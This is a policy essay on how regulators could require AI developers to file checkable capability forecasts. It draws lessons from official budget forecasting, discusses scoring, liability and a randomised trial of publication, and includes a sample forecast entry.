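Leaders can also avoid a bad record by making no specific predictions. Redwood Research worried that criticising Amodei's forecast would discourage others from making clear ones, and offered to praise chief executives who made checkable short-term predictions. It also said it trusted precise claims in Anthropic's formal safety documents more than Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, because the documents have more safeguards against false statements. If so, developers' interview predictions may be a poor guide to how well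 they would forecast in a formal document.

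## How a requirement could be designed and tested

Forecasts in a formal filing would probably be more careful than those given in an interview, but how much more careful would depend on choices legislators have to make before the first filing. Most of these choices prevent one failure but make another more likely.

### Who reads the forecast, and when

Publishing forecasts lets everyone prepare and lets outside experts object, but it can also make a developer seem to accept whatever it predicts. *Has the OBR experiment been worthwhile?* (Chote, 2024) describes the same worry among British ministers about economic forecasts. They began publishing them in 1947, stopped in 1951, then restarted and stopped again before settling on publication in 1968. Alec Cairncross, who headed the Government Economic Service, explained in 1969 that ministers feared being wrong less than they feared that "an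 official forecast becomes in the act of publication a plan". A developer that published a 60% chance that its next model could help novices make biological weapons would have to explain why it was still building the model. The public would be right to ask, but expecting the question gives the developer a reason to publish a lower number.

A private filing avoids this problem if it stays private. In *The OBR*, Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) describe what looked like selective briefing about the UK's confidential budget forecast in late 2025, and argue that such a forecast should go to everybody or nobody. The full document then became accessible early by accident, and the chair of the forecasting office resigned. A listed developer's confidential forecast of when AI research will be automated would be worth at least as much to traders as the budget forecast.

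As a compromise, the regulator could receive the forecast immediately and publish it a year later, or once the last date it covers had passed. By then rivals and investors could do little with it, but outsiders could still score its accuracy. However, nobody outside government could use the forecast to prepare before its release. Developers might also still write with future readers in mind, since newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee became more conformist even though the public would not read their words for about five years.

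### Whose forecast it is

Pooling the forecasts of several developers, as signatories of the European Code have discussed, would hide each company's plans from its rivals, but it would also make it impossible to hold any one company accountable for its forecast. The average is also easy to misread. Suppose each of six developers gives its own model a 20% chance of reaching a tier within a year. The average is 20%, but the chance that at least one model reaches the tier is 74% if their chances are independent, and 20% only if they all succeed or fail together. A government preparing for the first dangerous model needs to know which figure is closer to the truth. Named forecasts show what each company expects, but they also reveal this to its investors and rivals.

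A developer could forecast with one agreed number or with separate estimates from staff. It could collect sealed estimates from the people who run its tests before any executive names a date, then file the median and the spread. This would make it harder for lawyers or a confident chief executive to change the number unnoticed. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, suggests internal prediction markets, in which employees receive money that they must use to bet on outcomes. However, staff can influence some of the events they would be betting on, and in a small team colleagues could guess who had made which forecast. An engineer's estimate that was twice the company's could also help a plaintiff in a lawsuit against the company.

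Asking developers for probabilities at three fixed dates, rather than for a single date, keeps readers from confusing the earliest date worth preparing for with the date the developer expects. Developers then have to defend three numbers instead of one, and the numbers may look more precise than the evidence allows, but these drawbacks seem small compared with the benefit of a forecast that outsiders can score.

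### Who decides whether it came true

A forecast needs a threshold that someone other than the developer can check. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that developers fell well short of this in mid-2025. Anthropic expected to reach its next safety level within two years but had not yet specified which capabilities would define it. xAI had named the tests it would use, but not the scores that would trigger a response or when it expected to reach them.

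Thresholds can be defined more tightly. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts* rewrites OpenAI's former Critical threshold for weapons as a set of comparisons. In one, a non-expert using the model develops a known threat, while a matched non-expert without the model fails to do so in the same time. A panel of experts judges how harmful the result would be. This is much clearer than "meaningfully improved assistance", but no responsible panel would let a volunteer make a real weapon. The judges would have to rely on harmless substitute tasks and argue about how well these represent the real one.

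Such studies are also slow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that large experiments with human participants can take months, while models advance from week to week. It proposes using data from earlier experiments to estimate how much newer models would help people. A neutral judge could use such an estimate to settle a forecast sooner, but the estimate would itself be a forecast.

Developers could also forecast early warning alerts, which are meant to come before a model reaches a dangerous capability level. Google has such alerts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was Google's first model to trigger one for chemical and biological risk, and that Google added safeguards in response. If an alert were tied to a fixed test score, a forecast of it would be easier to check than a forecast of the danger itself, and the alert would come while there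 was still time to act. But a developer could comply with such a rule while neglecting dangers that the test missed.

### Revision, scoring and lawsuits

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to let developers revise their forecasts freely. A developer could change its forecast on any day, without penalty, if it said whether the reason was a new test result, a change of plan or a change to the definition. To stop developers from waiting until the answer is clear, the regulator would have to average the score over every day the forecast was open. Suppose a developer puts the probability of a capability at 20% for eleven months and 95% for the last month, and the capability arrives. Its final forecast alone scores 0.0025, which is nearly perfect, but its average over the year is 0.59.

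The best guidance on whether to score accuracy or reasoning comes from the forecasting tournament, where people judged on both were nearly as accurate as the best group and wrote more persuasive explanations. A developer's accuracy score should compare each forecast with an outsider's forecast on the same question, because some years are harder to predict than others. Scores would still tempt a developer to influence the outcome, which makes neutral judges more important.

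Protection from liability would reduce the pressure to publish vague or low forecasts. The law could bar plaintiffs from using an honest forecast as evidence of negligence, but let them use the test results behind it. To qualify, the developer would have to keep dated records showing that its staff believed the forecast. This would be better than the American safe harbour for company forecasts, which can protect a forecast that the company did not believe. Victims would lose some useful evidence, and courts would still have to decide what counts as honest when a company's employees disagree. Abaluck would punish deliberate concealment severely, up to withdrawing a developer's permission to train new models. Combined with the liability protection, this would make it riskier for a developer to hide what it knew than to publish a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

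### Independent forecasters

A government could ask someone other than the developers to forecast capabilities, instead of trying to make developers candid. Many countries have faced this choice with their budgets, because a finance minister can avoid raising taxes by predicting rapid growth.

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries. On average, budget balances turned out worse than governments had forecast, by 0.2% of national income one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The American and British governments kept predicting that their deficits would disappear, and their three-year forecasts were too optimistic by about 3% of national income, roughly the size of the deficits themselves.

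Strict rules did not help. Euro countries promised to keep their deficits below 3% of national income, but their forecasts were even more optimistic than other countries' during booms. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* adds that most euro governments that had broken the limit kept forecasting, every year until the 2010 crisis, that they would soon be back under it. Frankel concludes that politicians met their targets by adjusting their forecasts rather than their policies. Similarly, if a law required expensive safeguards whenever an AI developer's own forecast exceeded 25%, many developers would probably forecast just under 25%.

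Frankel's preferred remedy is Chile's system, in which two panels of experts, not government officials, estimate the economy's long-run trend and the future price of copper. Chile's forecasts erred on the side of caution, even in booms. But the average errors Frankel gives cover 1977 to 2009, and the system began only in 2000, so some of that caution may predate the panels. Frankel also warns that politicians can outwit independent forecasters. American legislators gave tax cuts expiry dates that they intended to extend, which obliged the Congressional Budget Office to predict a smaller loss of revenue. A developer could mislead outside forecasters in a similar way by telling them it had no large training run planned.

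Until 2010, the UK Treasury's forecasts formally belonged to the Chancellor, the finance minister. Since then, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the official forecasts. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) sets out the OBR's protections. The OBR has a legal right to the government information it needs, and a committee of MPs must approve the appointment or dismissal of its leaders. The law also requires it to assess its own accuracy every year.

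The OBR's record is respectable. Laura Gardiner, its chief of staff, told the inquiry behind the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *The UK’s fiscal framework* (2025) that, leaving aside the pandemic, its forecasts had tended to be more accurate and less biased than the Treasury's. Gardiner was assessing her own organisation, however, and a commentary from its early years, *OBR: so far, we're less reliable than the Treasury*, reported that its growth forecasts had been considerably less accurate than those of the previous twenty years. The two institutions also made their forecasts in different decades, so neither comparison isolates the effect of independence.

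The OBR's independence has not stopped it from being too optimistic about long-range growth. The OBR, quoted by the financial news service MNI, found that it had underestimated growth by an average of 0.4 percentage points one year ahead and overestimated it by 0.7 points five years ahead. Outside forecasters had made nearly the same errors, at 0.5 and 0.6 points respectively. An independent body can remove a politician's motive for optimism, but it will share the habits of its profession. Most outside experts underestimated recent AI progress, so an independent panel might well have done so too.

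The OBR's yearly reports are useful because they break forecast errors down by cause. In March 2022 the OBR underestimated the coming year's borrowing by £29.3 billion. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2023) attributes £52.1 billion of extra borrowing to later changes in government policy and £5.7 billion to the economy, partly offset by £28.5 billion from other factors. Someone who saw only the total would miss how far the errors cancelled out. A similar report from a developer would separate changes of plan from misjudgments of the technology.

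The OBR also believes that publishing details of its forecasts improves its work. Its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2017) calls this self-discipline, because having to justify a forecast "forces you to make only those judgements you are willing to defend". Supporters of publication expect a similar effect on developers. But forecasters may also drop a sound hunch because they cannot document it.

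### What outsiders cannot see

Independent forecasters of AI have no access to unreleased models, whereas the OBR has access to government information. Tom Josephs, one of the OBR's leaders, told the Lords committee that budget watchdogs in other countries do not get this access because they only comment on policy from the sidelines. Most AI forecasters are in the same position. Developers can study small trial runs and half-trained models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how the internal mechanism behind a capability sometimes forms before the model displays it. Outsiders see a model months later, if the developer releases it at all. Developers still have to be careful with this early evidence, because some training runs turn out very differently from others.

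Access to inside information would not guarantee accurate forecasts. The OBR sees far more detail about the public finances than private forecasters do, yet Gardiner described its borrowing forecasts as about as accurate as theirs. One reason is that the OBR must assume the government will do what it has announced, while private forecasters do not have to. An AI forecasting body should therefore be free to doubt a developer's stated plans.

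Abaluck proposes that a public agency or a contractor build several AI forecasters and give them access that outsiders now lack, to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. The forecasters would estimate the chance of specified disasters within one, three, six and twelve months if development continued. If the probability rose too high, regulators would pause development until it fell. To protect trade secrets, the forecasters would run on isolated computers and release only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.

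Abaluck's proposal would use both AI models and superforecasters until the models caught up. In June 2026 the best models forecast about as accurately as the median member of the public but less accurately than superforecasters. The agency would first test its forecasters on frequent events, such as release dates and the scores of unreleased models. It would also hide from developers which models were judging them, to guard against collusion.

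If regulation required a pause after every high forecast, only low forecasts would be tested, and nobody would learn whether the pauses were necessary. The agency could also overstate the risk if it used the highest of several risk estimates as its headline figure, an option Abaluck mentions. If four risks were each truly 5%, and the estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest estimate would average about 8%. Abaluck says that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would demand immediate action, but otherwise leaves the threshold for a pause to separate analysis.

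An outside body would also depend on the companies it monitored. Curtice and colleagues worry that the OBR relies on analysts in government departments and has to negotiate its budget with the Treasury. AI forecasters would need developers' engineers to explain what the records meant, and might hesitate to offend the developers. Even so, readers could compare an outside forecast with the developer's own, and the developer could not slant both.

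### A sample entry

Abaluck's template for forecasting a biological disaster specifies the event being assumed, the number of deaths, the deadline, the place and how much the model must have contributed. A capability forecast can be simpler because no disaster has to happen. The following example is from an imaginary developer and is dated 1 January 2027.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Without human help, a model takes full control of a simulated company network, while human defenders try to stop it, in at least five of ten attempts |
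| Evidence that would settle it | A government testing body runs the attempts on a network the developer has never seen, with the model's safeguards off. The developer submits every new model within 30 days of first using it, and that first day counts as the date of arrival |
| By 30 June 2027 | 25% |
| By 31 December 2027 | 50% |
| By 31 December 2028 | 80% |
| Main assumption | A training run with three times the computing power of the last one finishes by August 2027. If the developer cancels it, the probabilities are 25%, 35% and 60% |
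| What would change the estimate | A test of the current model in March. If it completes half the stages of the attack, the December 2027 figure rises to about 70%; if not, it falls to about 30%. The developer thinks the two results equally likely |

Readers can use the last row to check the forecast before anything happens. The average of 70% and 30% is 50%, which matches the current forecast. A developer that thought it was equally likely to move to 70% or 50% should already forecast 60%.

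If a model first met the threshold in September 2027, the three forecasts would have an average Brier score of 0.12, where lower is better. If lawyers had cut the forecasts to 10%, 30% and 60%, the average would be 0.22. But if no model met the threshold by the end of 2028, the lowered forecasts would score better, at 0.15 compared with 0.32 for the originals. Only a long run of entries could show which set of forecasts was better.

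### A trial of publication

A regulator could test whether publishing forecasts improves them. Six developers would each forecast the Code's four risks twice a year. They would file every forecast privately with a body that could not use it for enforcement, as Japanese companies do in their government's survey. For each developer, the regulator would pick two of the four risks at random and require it to publish its forecasts for those two as well. The developer would learn which two before starting work, because accountability did little to improve the judgment of people who learned of it only after seeing the evidence.

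To find out whether publication makes developers' beliefs more accurate, the organisers would compare the Brier scores of private forecasts for risks with a published forecast and risks without one. The difference between the published and private forecasts for the same risk would show how much developers shaded the number they published. The private forecasts would also show whether developers revised in smaller steps when they had a public number to defend. The organisers would also record whether safeguards were ready before or after each capability appeared, and by how long.

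Each developer should have a separate draw to decide which forecasts it publishes. If every company published its cyber forecasts and kept its biological ones private, one surprise in cyber would affect all the published scores and could easily look like an effect of publication. With separate draws, though, a developer could copy a rival's published cyber forecast into its own private filing. Staff might also carry good habits from the forecasts they publish to the ones they don't. Both would make the published and private forecasts more alike, so the trial could understate a real benefit.

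The number of forecasts is the main obstacle. Each comparison pairs a forecast for a published risk with one for an unpublished risk from the same developer and round. Suppose the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05 at the usual level of significance. They need

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 / 0.05)² ≈ 125 pairs.

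Six developers forecasting four risks twice a year would make 48 forecasts annually, or 24 pairs. The trial would therefore need more than five years of filings, plus up to two more years for the last forecasts to resolve.

In practice the trial would need to run longer, because the forecasts aren't independent. A developer's January and July forecasts for the same risk cover many of the same months, so one breakthrough can make both wrong. If the differences in any two rounds had a correlation of 0.2, the 120 pairs from ten rounds would provide only as much information as 120 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 43, independent pairs. The trial could then reliably detect a difference of about 0.085, but not 0.05. Drawing new lots whenever a developer began forecasting a new tier would recover some of the lost precision.

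Even 0.05 is a large effect. Always reporting a probability 22 percentage points away from the one it believes would worsen a forecaster's expected Brier score by about that much. Shading forecasts by 10 points would worsen it by only 0.01, and detecting that from Brier scores would take about 3,100 pairs, or 130 years. A trial that found no difference in accuracy would therefore be only weak evidence against a modest effect of publication.

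### What the trial could show sooner

The organisers could detect shading much sooner, because they would not have to wait for outcomes. If the gaps between published and private numbers had a standard deviation of 15 points, 18 comparisons would be enough to detect an average gap of 10 points, and the trial would produce 24 in its first year. The comparison works only if the private filings are honest.

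Revisions would take a little longer to assess. From the second round onwards, each round would give 24 private revisions, half of them for risks with a published forecast. After two or three years the organisers could see whether increases tended to follow increases, and whether this happened more often where the developer had published a forecast. They would also have to look at the reasons given for the revisions, because a company that has announced a date may also be slower to change its plans.

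Independent experts could rate the reasoning from the first round, without knowing which forecasts were public. They should look for habits that correlated with accuracy in the tournament, such as asking how often similar things had happened before, and ignore length and polish. Better reasoning would be encouraging but not conclusive, because people's explanations in the laboratory did not predict their accuracy.

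The organisers could get accuracy results sooner by adding easier questions. If each of six developers forecast ten test scores for its unreleased models every quarter and published half of the forecasts, they would supply 120 pairs of published and unpublished forecasts a year. The scores would still share some causes, and skill at predicting next quarter's scores may not extend to predicting a dangerous capability two years away. But if publication did not improve forecasts that developers could check within weeks, there would be little reason to expect it to improve forecasts that might take years to check.

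Safeguards would take the longest to judge by results, because few models will cross a new tier during the trial. The organisers could instead record when each developer assigned staff and money to a safeguard, and how many months of work remained. In the sample entry, the developer forecasts a 25% chance of reaching the capability within six months. If its defences against theft would take nine months to install and nobody had started, an inspector could spot the problem in January, before anyone knew whether the forecast was right.
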